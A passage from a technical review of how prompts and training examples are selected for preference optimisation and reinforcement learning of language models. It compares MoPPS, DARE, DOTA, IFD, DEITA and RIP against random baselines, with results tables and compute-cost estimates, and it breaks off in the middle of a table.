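The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old results. With $\lambda = 0.5$, two correct answers out of eight give success and failure counts of 3 and 7, for an estimated success rate of 0.30. If the policy later gets six out of eight, the counts become 8 and 6 and the estimate rises to 0.57. Without this discounting, the estimate would be 0.50, because the early failures would still have full weight.

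MoPPS draws a random success rate for each prompt from the Beta distribution defined by that prompt's two counts, then chooses the prompts with draws closest to 0.5. The draws vary widely when the counts are low, so prompts with little history can still be chosen.

Qu and colleagues tested MoPPS with reinforcement learning on mathematics, number puzzles and geometry. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success was above 0.5 and rose during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MoPPS averaged 51.8% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.6% when trained on randomly chosen prompts. Another method reached 52.0% by checking the model's actual answers before choosing prompts, but it needed four times as many answers.

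MoPPS can't help with a prompt it has never seen, since the counts of 1 and 1 contain no information about it. Almost every prompt would be new for a developer who pays for only one comparison per prompt. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts a new prompt's failure rate from similar prompts. The policy answers a small reference set, and the prediction is a weighted average of the failure rates in that set, with more weight on prompts closer in content to the new one. If three reference prompts have failure rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.60.

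For prompts the policy has already answered, Zhou and colleagues estimate its current failure rate by reweighting the old answers instead of generating new ones. Each answer's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that generated it, with limits to prevent extreme values. If two wrong answers each have a weight of 0.5 and two correct ones have weights of 1 and 2, the estimated failure rate is $1/4$. This is lower than the one-half of stored answers that are wrong because the policy has become less likely to repeat those mistakes.

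One experiment compared several predictors while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 35,500 mathematics problems. Each was used to find prompts with a failure rate of 0.5. The table shows how far the prompts' failure rates were from this target on average, measured on 200 held-out prompts, and the trained model's accuracy on 500 test problems.

| Predictor | Average distance from 0.5 | Final accuracy (%) |
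|---|---|---|
| None (random prompts) | 0.372 | 67.4 |
| Policy states its own chance of success | 0.369 | 69.8 |
| Entropy at the start of an answer | 0.312 | 69.0 |
| Failure rate of stored answers | 0.299 | 67.9 |
| MoPPS-style counts | 0.284 | 69.7 |
| Similarity to 256 reference prompts | 0.278 | 69.4 |
| Reweighted old answers | 0.189 | 69.8 |
| Eight fresh answers to each prompt | 0.169 | not given |

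Much of the distance in the last row must be due to chance. Even if every prompt had a true failure rate of 0.5, rates measured from eight answers would differ from it by 0.14 on average. Reweighting old answers therefore came close to the best possible result. Asking the policy to estimate its own chance of success was hardly better than choosing at random, yet it led to the joint highest final accuracy. The differences in accuracy are all small for a test of 500 problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that choosing prompts by difficulty mostly makes training faster and does little for the final result.

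Predictions also become less accurate as the model trains. For all the existing methods tested, errors began to grow after about 40 training steps, as the policy learned to solve problems it had failed before. Qu and colleagues saw the effect in training too. A version of their method that measured every prompt once at the start and never updated the estimates did well early on, but its accuracy later declined. Probes have a further problem, because training changes the activations they read. The loss of accuracy matters less if a developer chooses all the prompts before a single round of DPO. With several rounds, the developer should grade a fresh sample of prompts before each one.

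### Aiming for the middle

Both MoPPS and DARE select prompts with failure rates near 0.5 instead of those with the highest rates. Under the pass-or-fail model, these prompts are the most likely to produce one good and one bad answer.

Choosing the prompts with the highest predicted failure also selects many whose chance of failure the predictor has overestimated, and prompts that no policy could answer well. Suppose that 20,000 prompts include 200 that are cut off mid-sentence, on which the policy always fails, and 300 sound but very hard ones, on which it nearly always fails. Even a perfect predictor would rank these 500 highest, so 40% of a 500-prompt selection would be damaged text.

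A prediction of 0.5 can mean either that the policy fails half the time or that the prediction is uninformative. Random judging errors also pull failure rates towards 0.5. The range of difficulty sampled can also be narrower than it looks. Zhou and colleagues describe their sampling rule as one that keeps easy and hard prompts in training, but under the settings in their main experiments, a prompt with an estimated failure rate of 0.3 gets a weight of only $0.84^{50}$, or about one six-thousandth of the weight at 0.5.

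For open-ended prompts, medium difficulty depends on the standard for a passing answer. A developer can make a model fail almost any prompt half the time by raising or lowering that standard, and two good answers may still make a useful pair. The case for choosing prompts of medium difficulty is therefore strongest in the reinforcement-learning experiments, where answers are either right or wrong.

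### Choosing clusters of questions in DOTA

DOTA was designed for preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, use it to predict which groups of questions will produce pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. It works as follows:

1. The policy answers a random 3% of the questions, and a reward model marks the chosen and rejected answers.
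2. These examples adjust an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Training moves each question's numbers closer to those of its own question-and-answers example and away from those of others. Questions that lead to similar pairs should then lie close together.
3. A standard algorithm sorts all the questions into clusters, about 125 for one dataset.
4. DOTA takes a few questions from the cluster with the highest score. The policy answers them, the reward model labels the pairs, and the pairs join the training set.
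5. The cluster gets a new score based on those pairs, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until DOTA has used 30% of the questions.
6. The policy trains on the pairs and becomes the new reference model. The whole process runs for three rounds, without repeating the first three steps.

Zhang and colleagues score a pair by its preference perplexity. Despite the name, this is a difference between two log-probabilities:

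$$\mathrm{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$$

It is positive when the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. A cluster's score adds a bonus to the average PFP of its pairs so far:

$$Q_j = \overline{\mathrm{PFP}}_j + \frac{K}{1+N}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_j + 1}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clusters, $N$ the number of draws so far and $n_j$ the number from cluster $j$. This rule, an upper confidence bound, favours clusters that have scored well and those that DOTA has rarely tried. With 125 clusters, the bonus is about 2.2 for a cluster drawn once in 125 draws and falls to 0.1 for one drawn ten times in 1,250.

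DOTA trains on every pair it labels in step 4, so it could in principle need fewer human labels than a method that labels everything and then discards most of it. But people would have to label each small batch before DOTA could choose the next. In the experiments, a reward model did all the labelling, even for HH-RLHF, which came with human judgements.

The table shows the results on HH-RLHF. Compute is in units of $10^{18}$ operations, and the scores are averages over four open-ended tests judged by language models.

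| Model | Compute, random 30% | Compute, DOTA | Compute, all questions | Score, random 30% | Score, DOTA | Score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 57.2 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 69.2 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 73.7 |

DOTA matched or nearly matched training on all the questions at less than a third of the cost. Random selection cost the same, so the saving comes from using fewer questions. DOTA's selection method added about four points over random selection, and about three points on tests with objective answers, including mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues also report competitive results using Qwen3-4B with 30% of the questions in two other datasets, UltraChat-200k and UltraFeedback.

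They justify PFP with an argument about gradients. If the policy is still close to the reference, the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}$$

This step is reasonable because Zhang and colleagues refresh the reference before the policy moves far from it, and with their settings the factor they treat as one half stays between 0.42 and 0.58. They then claim that the pairs with the largest log-ratio are "mathematically guaranteed" to give the strongest learning signal. That doesn't follow, because the value of a function doesn't determine its gradient. For a policy with only two possible answers and an adjustable score for each, $z_w$ and $z_l$, the log-ratio is $z_l - z_w$. Its gradient is 1 for $z_l$ and −1 for $z_w$, whatever the log-ratio is.

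In a real language model, unlikely tokens tend to produce larger gradients, so an improbable chosen answer might well give both a high PFP and a large gradient. An improbable rejected answer can also give a large gradient, but it lowers the PFP. Length also affects PFP, which sums log-probabilities over whole answers. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 per token, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of 0.5, the PFP is $120 - 50 = 70$, even though the policy predicts the chosen answer better per token. A large gradient isn't always useful either, since a pair also gets a high PFP if the policy ranks the answers correctly but the reward model mislabels them.

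The case for PFP therefore depends on the experiments, which are fairly encouraging. When Zhang and colleagues generated pairs for every question and kept the 30% with the highest PFP, the results were about as good as the full method's. With a weaker reward model, DOTA still beat random selection by about four points on average. Taking equal numbers from every cluster barely improved on random selection, so the clusters alone explain little of the gain. Always choosing the cluster with the highest average PFP did better, and the bonus added about two more points on the objective tests. That increase is surprising because the bonus is small compared with PFP, which can reach 70 for one pair.

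The evidence for adjusting the embedding model is less clear. In one comparison, the results without this step match those for random selection to the last digit, which suggests one set of figures may have been copied from the other. In a separate experiment on HH-RLHF, the average score was 67.4 without the step and 69.3 with it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may fail for questions very unlike the 3% used to train it. They also note that if the judge shares the reward model's biases, part of the measured improvement may reflect those biases instead of better answers.

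## Instruction-tuning scores tested on preference data

InsTag, DEITA and IFD all had their early successes in instruction tuning, usually on pools of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Real pools are often larger and more mixed. If a score can't beat random selection on those pools even for instruction tuning, the task it was designed for, there is less reason to expect it to work on preference pairs.

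### Random selection from very large pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 examples at a time from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and from the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000. They tested IFD and cross-entropy, which adds up the surprise of every token in an example, whereas perplexity averages it. For comparison, they drew five random sets of the same size. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

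| Model and pool | Five random draws, lowest to highest | IFD | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | 51.6 to 54.0 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, WildChat | 58.5 to 59.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama3-8B, WildChat | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.1 | 54.1 |

IFD did worse than the worst random draw in three of the four settings. Cross-entropy did so in both OpenHermes settings, and beat the best random draw only once, by less than a point. The random draws differed by up to 2.4 points, so a gain of one or two points over a single random sample could easily be luck.

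Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no method significantly better than random selection. Those tests add little because they appear to pool results from different benchmarks, on which the same model scored from about 35 to more than 80. A two-point gain would be almost undetectable against that spread. The comparison with the five draws is more informative.

One explanation is that the highest-scoring examples resemble each other. A random sample keeps roughly the same variety as the pool. When Xia and colleagues sorted OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest scores within each, the cross-entropy result rose from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama3-8B and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2-7B. The IFD result rose 2.4 points with Llama3-8B and fell half a point with Qwen2-7B. Both scores still fell short of the average for random draws, which was 53.0 with Llama3-8B and 58.1 with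 Qwen2-7B.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a pool of 5.8 million examples and a random subset of 200,000. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples from each and tested it on seven tasks, including AlpacaEval. Because two source datasets made up most of the pool, one of their random baselines took equal numbers of examples from each source.

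| Selection | Average, pool of 200,000 | AlpacaEval, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million | AlpacaEval, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 18.4 | 40.7 | 15.1 |
| Random, equal shares per source | 42.2 | 33.2 | 41.1 | 29.0 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 44.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 4.3 | 30.4 | 2.5 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 12.9 | 38.9 | 12.5 |

IFD and both perplexity rules did worse than random selection on average, and all three did worse with the larger pool than with the smaller one. The drop with the larger pool is likely due to more extreme selection, since 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one.

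IFD beat the better random baseline on AlpacaEval by 13 points with the small pool and 16 with the large one, but it did worse elsewhere, especially on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. When Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples instead of 10,000, IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval and 17.0 on SQuAD, while balanced random selection scored 43.2 and 87.9. They attribute IFD's high AlpacaEval scores to the sources it tends to select from, since training on answers written by GPT models raises scores on that test. Most experiments on preference data use only chat benchmarks, where a loss like the one on SQuAD would never appear.

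RDS+, the method that consistently beat random selection, measures similarity rather than difficulty. It favours training examples whose internal representation in the model is close to that of a few sample questions from the target task. With 326,000 examples it averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection. Ivison and colleagues also tried prompts from Arena-Hard as the sample questions. On a later pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 selected examples, this raised the AlpacaEval score to 84.5, the best of any selection, but lowered the average to 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. Choosing training data that resembles a chat benchmark's prompts can therefore improve chat scores while weakening other abilities. A complexity score that favours prompts like those in Arena-Hard may have a similar effect.

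Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, varied the source datasets, the number of examples selected and the benchmarks. They similarly found that the selection strategies they tested often failed to beat random baselines consistently, and that selecting the data often cost more than training on all of it.

### IFD, DEITA and the full dataset in 2026

The scores did better in a more recent comparison. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, used IFD and DEITA to choose 10% of two instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the selected data. GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The first two columns of results give the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points. The other three give the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

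| Model and data | IFD's margin over full data | DEITA's margin | AlpacaEval 2, full data | AlpacaEval 2, IFD | AlpacaEval 2, DEITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 20 | 8 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | 19 | 11 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 25 | 10 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 29 | 14 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 11.3 |

In the direct comparisons, models trained on the 10% subsets chosen by either IFD or DEITA beat models trained on the full dataset in every setting, and IFD beat DEITA by a wide margin. The subset models also did better on most of the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Their length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2 were much weaker. Full-data models beat each method in three of the four settings, although Han and Huang describe the full-data models as weaker on this benchmark too. The two full-data results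 for Alpaca-GPT4 are identical to the last digit for two different models, so one of them may be a copying error.

Training on the full dataset gave the highest score in all four settings on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions on matters such as format, keywords and length. Selecting data by instruction-following difficulty (IFD) scored 2 to 7 points lower, and selecting by DEITA scored 3 to 12 points lower. Han and Huang suggest that following instructions precisely depends more on seeing many kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example.

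The main comparison does not include a random 10% sample. In their work on chip design, Shen and colleagues found that random subsets could beat the full dataset, so some of the advantage over full data may come simply from training on less data. The comparison of IFD with DEITA avoids this problem because both selected the same share of the data.

Han and Huang also tested whether a difficult example helps a model with related tasks. They put each example into the prompt as a demonstration and measured how much it reduced the IFD of similar examples. Difficulty and usefulness as a demonstration were at most loosely related. In Alpaca-GPT4, the tenth of examples with the highest IFD shared 10.1% of its members with the tenth that made the best demonstrations, about what two random selections would share. In WizardLM, the overlap was 14.4%. The rank correlations over the whole datasets were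 positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract describes the relationship as negative.

None of these experiments used preference pairs. Han and Huang expect their method, which selects the best demonstrations, to transfer to DPO, but they didn't test this.

### How RIP chooses prompts

Yu and colleagues tested instruction-tuning scores on preference data as baselines for their own filter, RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences). The policy, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts. A reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst answers to each prompt for DPO, and no person judged any of the answers.

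RIP keeps a prompt if its pair passes three tests:

- The rejected answer's reward is at or above the median for all rejected answers.
- The rejected answer's length is at or above the median.
- The gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers is below the median.

The reasoning is that when a prompt is unclear, the policy's answers vary widely and the worst of them is poor. If the three tests were independent, one prompt in eight, or 2,500, would pass them all, but 4,538 did, partly because a high reward for the rejected answer leaves less room for a large gap.

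RIP selects prompts for which even the worst of 64 answers is fairly good, which is almost the opposite of looking for prompts on which the policy fails.

### The scores on WildChat prompts

As baselines, Yu and colleagues filtered the same 20,000 prompts by InsTag's tag count, answer perplexity and IFD. They also had Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct judge how useful each prompt was, either with a yes or no or on a scale from 0 to 5, and averaged five judgements per prompt. For the last row of the table, they kept every prompt but replaced the worst answer in each pair with one from the bottom quarter of the scores.

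| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before DPO | none | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| InsTag difficulty | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Prompt judge, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Prompt judge, yes or no | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Answer perplexity | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
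| IFD | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| No filter, milder rejected answer | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |

DPO on unfiltered prompts accounts for most of the improvement over the original policy. Compared with no filtering, the filters based on the prompt alone scored one to three points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and one to four points higher on the other two benchmarks, with fewer prompts. Yu and colleagues stress the losses and conclude that filters from instruction tuning don't work as well on preference data. But a developer who cares about WildBench could reasonably prefer the prompt judge to no filter, and the judge's yes-or-no version achieved its gains with about a fifth of the prompts.

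Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way, and they don't account for variation between training runs. InsTag's gain of 1.1 points there could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judge's gain of 4.1 points and IFD's loss of 5.7 are harder to attribute to chance.

The filters that use a language model to rate prompts improved scores only on Arena-Hard and WildBench. These are the two benchmarks whose prompts were selected using a similar rating, which may explain part of the gain. The model rated usefulness, not complexity, so the results are weak evidence about a complexity score such as DEITA's, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

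In the last row, changing the rejected answer while keeping every prompt gave 40.7 on Arena-Hard and 44.5 on WildBench, about as good as the prompt judge and answer perplexity. Those filters may therefore help mainly because they remove pairs with a very bad rejected answer, a problem developers can address without scoring prompts.

Answer length affects the comparison too. The policy trained on the IFD selection wrote AlpacaEval 2 answers averaging 1,655 characters, compared with 2,134 for the policy trained without a filter. Its raw win rate was 37.6%, compared with 45.9% without a filter, but its length-controlled rate was less than a point lower. Arena-Hard's basic score doesn't correct for length, so shorter answers may explain part of IFD's poor result there. They can't explain all of it, because the policies trained with the yes-or-no judge and with answer perplexity also wrote shorter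 Arena-Hard answers than the unfiltered policy but scored higher.

### A random half of the same prompts

All the filters reduce the number of prompts, so a fair comparison is with a random selection of the same size. The benchmark results include no such comparison for the instruction-tuning scores. For RIP, Yu and colleagues plot results for unfiltered sets of various sizes and report that RIP beat them at every size.

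There is one comparison of tag counts with equal-sized training sets, but it uses the average ArmoRM reward on 470 validation prompts instead of a benchmark. Each row shows a policy trained on 10,000 prompts.

| Prompts eligible for selection | Validation reward |
|---|---|
| All (random selection) | 0.1820 |
| At least 2 tags | 0.1826 |
| At least 3 tags | 0.1812 |
| At least 4 tags | 0.1815 |
| At least 5 tags | 0.1818 |

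Requiring more tags brought no visible benefit. Three of the four thresholds did slightly worse than chance, and the differences between tag counts were a small fraction of the gap between training on all 20,000 prompts (0.1831) and RIP (0.1898).

The comparison also affects how to read the "InsTag difficulty" row in the benchmark table. Yu and colleagues chose the threshold that did best on validation, which was two tags, so they trained on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from those with at least two tags. This filter is very mild, and the row's results are probably close to what a random half of the prompts would have scored. If so, a random half would also have gained about a point on Arena-Hard and WildBench over using all 20,000 prompts, and the other filters' gains over that baseline overstate how much selecting prompts by score helped.

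IFD and perplexity have no random baseline of the same size, but Yu and colleagues tried several ranges of each.

| Score | Part of the ranking kept | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| IFD | Lowest quarter | 0.1815 |
| IFD | Lowest half | 0.1823 |
| IFD | Lowest three quarters | 0.1832 |
| IFD | Highest three quarters | 0.1835 |
| Answer perplexity | Highest three quarters | 0.1833 |
| Answer perplexity | Highest half | 0.1827 |
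| Answer perplexity | Highest quarter | 0.1797 |

Removing the quarter of preference pairs with the lowest IFD was hardly better than removing the quarter with the highest, so the direction of the ranking seems to have made little difference. In the original instruction-tuning experiments, by contrast, the lowest-scoring examples gave the worst results of any method. For perplexity, rewards fell as the selection became stricter, and the quarter with the most surprising answers gave the lowest reward in the table. Some of that decline must come from having fewer prompts, but there is no way to tell how much without random sets of 5,000 for comparison.

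It is also unclear which IFD selection produced the drop on Arena-Hard. Yu and colleagues report that they kept the highest-scoring three quarters of the prompts, which would be about 15,000, but they list 9,902 training examples.

### Where RIP's advantage comes from

RIP beat every other filter on all three benchmarks, by nine points or more on AlpacaEval 2. It also had more information, because it uses the rewards of both answers, while the prompt-only filters use neither answer and IFD and perplexity use only the chosen one. Yu and colleagues tuned RIP and the baselines on the validation reward, but RIP had three thresholds to adjust and each baseline had only one or two settings.

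Filtering on the rejected answer's reward alone raised the validation reward from 0.1831 to 0.1880, about three quarters of RIP's full gain. Filtering on the chosen answer's reward raised it only to 0.1841. This may be one reason why IFD and perplexity, which Yu and colleagues computed on the chosen answer, achieved so little.

ArmoRM labelled the pairs, supplied two of the filter's three measurements, and scored the validation answers used to choose the thresholds and the stopping point. The final benchmarks use other judges, so the gain isn't circular, but it depends on the reward model. When Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct graded the answers instead, RIP improved AlpacaEval 2 from 40.1 to 44.3, Arena-Hard from 41.1 to 42.5 and WildBench from 42.5 to 43.9. The AlpacaEval 2 gain was less than half as large as with ArmoRM.

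A test on a larger model, Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, supports the method more strongly. Yu and colleagues started with 40,000 prompts and reused the thresholds they had tuned for the 8-billion-parameter model. RIP kept 17,725 prompts and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 54.3 to 67.7 and the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. Because the thresholds weren't retuned, overfitting is unlikely to explain these gains.

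### Pairs with human labels

Yu and colleagues also used HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts, each with two answers drawn from a range of language models. People had rated the answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, and a weighted sum of the ratings determined which answer was labelled as chosen.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
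|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| Prompt judge, 0 to 5 | 5,376 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

In this test, the prompt judge raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.6 points, whereas on WildChat it had lowered the score by a point. The test did not include the instruction-tuning scores themselves (tag counts, perplexity and IFD), so the evidence against them on preference data comes entirely from experiments that used labels from a reward model.

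RIP's result on HelpSteer2 is also odd. After trying different measurements, Yu and colleagues settled on the length of the rejected answer alone and kept the half of the pairs with the longer rejected answers. This filter uses the human ratings only to identify the rejected answer, yet it did better on the validation prompts than filtering on the ratings. It gave a reward of 0.1513, compared with 0.1480 for the best range of rejected ratings, 0.1482 for the quarter of pairs with the smallest rating gaps, and 0.1458 for no filter. ArmoRM also supplied these validation rewards, which could have favoured the length filter if ArmoRM scores longer answers higher.

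The absolute scores are far below those on WildChat, but the human labels may not be the cause. In the WildChat experiment, the policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt and learned from the best and worst. In HelpSteer2, each prompt had only two answers, both written by other models.

### Agreement between answers and quality ratings

He and colleagues made a similar comparison with different data and a different policy, and got their best results from prompts with low variance in their grades. They calculated the variance from five answers per prompt and counted 1.5 or less as low. Using these prompts instead of more variable ones raised scores by up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

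The low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two large language models had both rated 5 for quality, by an average of 2.2 points over six benchmarks. This baseline, which He and colleagues call InsTag, uses a language model's judgment of whether a prompt is good, like the prompt judge in the RIP experiment, and doesn't count tags. The result is therefore evidence against quality ratings but doesn't test the number of tags.

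A second experiment comes closer to a comparison with a random baseline. He and colleagues improved a preference dataset in steps while keeping it at 14,000 pairs, and selected prompts by variance in the last step. The average over five benchmarks rose from 44.6 to 45.7. Arena-Hard gained 2.1 points and WildBench 1.2, while LiveBench, which has checkable answers, stayed the same. A smaller dataset can't explain the gain, because the number of pairs didn't change. But the gain of about one point is modest, and they don't report how much the average would vary between repeated runs.

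RIP and the variance filter both select prompts that get consistently similar answers, and both did better than asking a language model to rate the prompt. RIP uses 64 answers from the policy, while the variance filter uses five from different models. Both methods require a model to grade the answers first, so a developer who has only the prompts cannot use either.

### Scoring costs and sampling costs

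In instruction tuning, the answers already exist, so most of the compute for selection goes to reading the pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to read or write one token and $6N$ to train on it. Han and Huang count two readings per example for IFD, 15 or 16 for some newer methods including their own, and 2,000 for NUGGETS. Xia and colleagues gave up on NUGGETS because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

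Suppose a developer scores a pool with IFD and trains for two passes on the top 5%. For each selected example, the model must process 20 examples twice, which takes about $80N$ operations per token if prompts are short. Training on the selected example takes $12N$. Scoring therefore uses nearly seven times as much compute as training, though the total is still well below the $240N$ needed to train on all 20. The compute used for scoring depends on the size of the pool, not the number selected, so its share of the total shrinks as the selection grows. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+ became more compute-efficient than random selection only at about 326,000 selected examples.

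Preference data also requires compute to sample answers. The estimates below apply the same rule to a pool of 20,000 prompts, from which the developer selects 5,000 for one pass of DPO. They assume an 8-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of the same size, prompts of 200 tokens and answers of 500 tokens. The 405-billion-parameter judge reads 400 tokens per prompt, including its instructions, and outputs a number. One unit is the compute needed to sample a thousand answers.

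| Selection | Scoring | Sampling | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 6 | 10 | 40 | 56 |
| IFD on one unjudged answer | 14 | 25 | 40 | 79 |
| 405-billion-parameter prompt judge | 579 | 10 | 40 | 629 |
| RIP with 8 answers per prompt | 160 | 160 | 40 | 360 |
| RIP with 64 answers per prompt | 1,280 | 1,280 | 40 | 2,600 |
| No selection, all 20,000 prompts | 0 | 40 | 160 | 200 |

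A prompt-only score can still take a lot of computing time. Asking the large judge about a prompt takes as much as sampling 29 answers from the small policy, which is enough to run the 8-answer version of RIP instead. Yu and colleagues found that RIP with 8 answers per prompt achieved a bit more than half the validation gain of RIP with 64. The large judge and both versions of RIP also take more computing time than training on the whole pool, in line with what Diddee and Ippolito found for instruction tuning.

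If people supply the labels, these differences in compute matter much less. The row with the most compute would take about 80 hours on one GPU sustaining 100 trillion operations per second, though writing answers is usually slower because a model produces tokens one at a time. Training on the whole pool would require 15,000 additional human judgements, which would almost certainly cost more than the GPU time. It could therefore make sense to have a reward model score the answers and choose the prompts, then pay people to compare answers only for the prompts that remain. Yu and colleagues came close to this design but didn't test it. On WildChat the reward model's labels were also the training labels, and on HelpSteer2 people had labelled every pair before the filter removed half of them.

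## What training on harder prompts does

Developers need training runs to learn whether they should use their labels on the hardest prompts, even if their difficulty score is perfect. The clearest evidence comes from runs on prompts whose difficulty the researchers set themselves.

### Four, five or six constraints

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) controlled difficulty by adding constraints that a program can check. They defined 23 constraints, such as using an exact number of parentheses or starting the sixth sentence with a given word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote everyday requests, such as one for a graduation speech, and worked four, five or six constraints into each. This produced 48,000 prompts, about 16,000 for each number of constraints.

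The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 64 answers to each prompt, and a program counted how many constraints each answer met. Kim and colleagues then paired answers whose counts differed by a fixed margin. With a margin of three, for example, the chosen answer met three more constraints than the rejected one. They trained the policy with DPO on the same number of pairs at each level.

The table shows the percentage of test answers that met every constraint, for a margin of three. IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints. The other tests use four, five or six of IFEval's constraints, which differ from those in training.

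| Training prompts | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Five-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before DPO) | 71.71 | 27.77 | 14.15 | 7.34 |
| Four constraints | 79.70 | 38.41 | 21.15 | 14.27 |
| Five constraints | 79.51 | 38.66 | 21.48 | 14.70 |
| Six constraints | 77.83 | 36.42 | 20.15 | 12.28 |

Training on the hardest prompts, those with six constraints, gave the smallest gains on every test, including the six-constraint test. It still raised the score on that test from 7.34 to 12.28.

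Kim and colleagues conclude that moderately difficult prompts work best, but the easiest prompts they tried had four constraints. Before training, the policy met every constraint in only 28% of its answers to the four-constraint test. The experiment therefore compares hard prompts with very hard ones, and easier prompts might have worked better.

The fixed margin of three constraints also complicates the comparison, because it is 75% of the constraints in a four-constraint prompt but only 50% in a six-constraint prompt. Pairs from four-constraint prompts with a margin of two also differ by 50%, and training on them gave 79.36 on IFEval and 14.78 on the six-constraint test, still better than training on six-constraint prompts with a margin of three. The smaller relative margin therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although the number of pairs may have differed between the two margins.

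The result is less clear for pairs built by tree search. In this method, the policy tries several continuations of a partial answer, and each pair consists of two answers with the same opening. With a margin of three, training on four-constraint and six-constraint prompts gave nearly equal scores on both the six-constraint test (14.40 and 14.45) and the five-constraint test (21.60 and 21.64). This weakens the claim by Kim and colleagues that moderate prompts do better on all the tests with both methods. With a margin of two, however, four-constraint training did clearly better on the six-constraint test, by 15.66 to 12.84. Over both methods and both margins, four-constraint training did better in 14 of 16 comparisons.

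Comparisons that use equal numbers of training pairs also don't account for the extra sampling that hard prompts require. The policy rarely meets enough of the constraints in hard prompts, so a developer must sample from more prompts to get the same number of usable pairs.

### The hardest quarter of UltraFeedback

Xiao and colleagues ranked the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, which are ordinary requests, using the average reward of ten answers to each as the measure of difficulty. They trained each policy on the hardest quarter and, in three more runs, on random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. Each preference pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers, as scored by a reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that had received instruction tuning but no preference training.

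| Training prompts | Tulu | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
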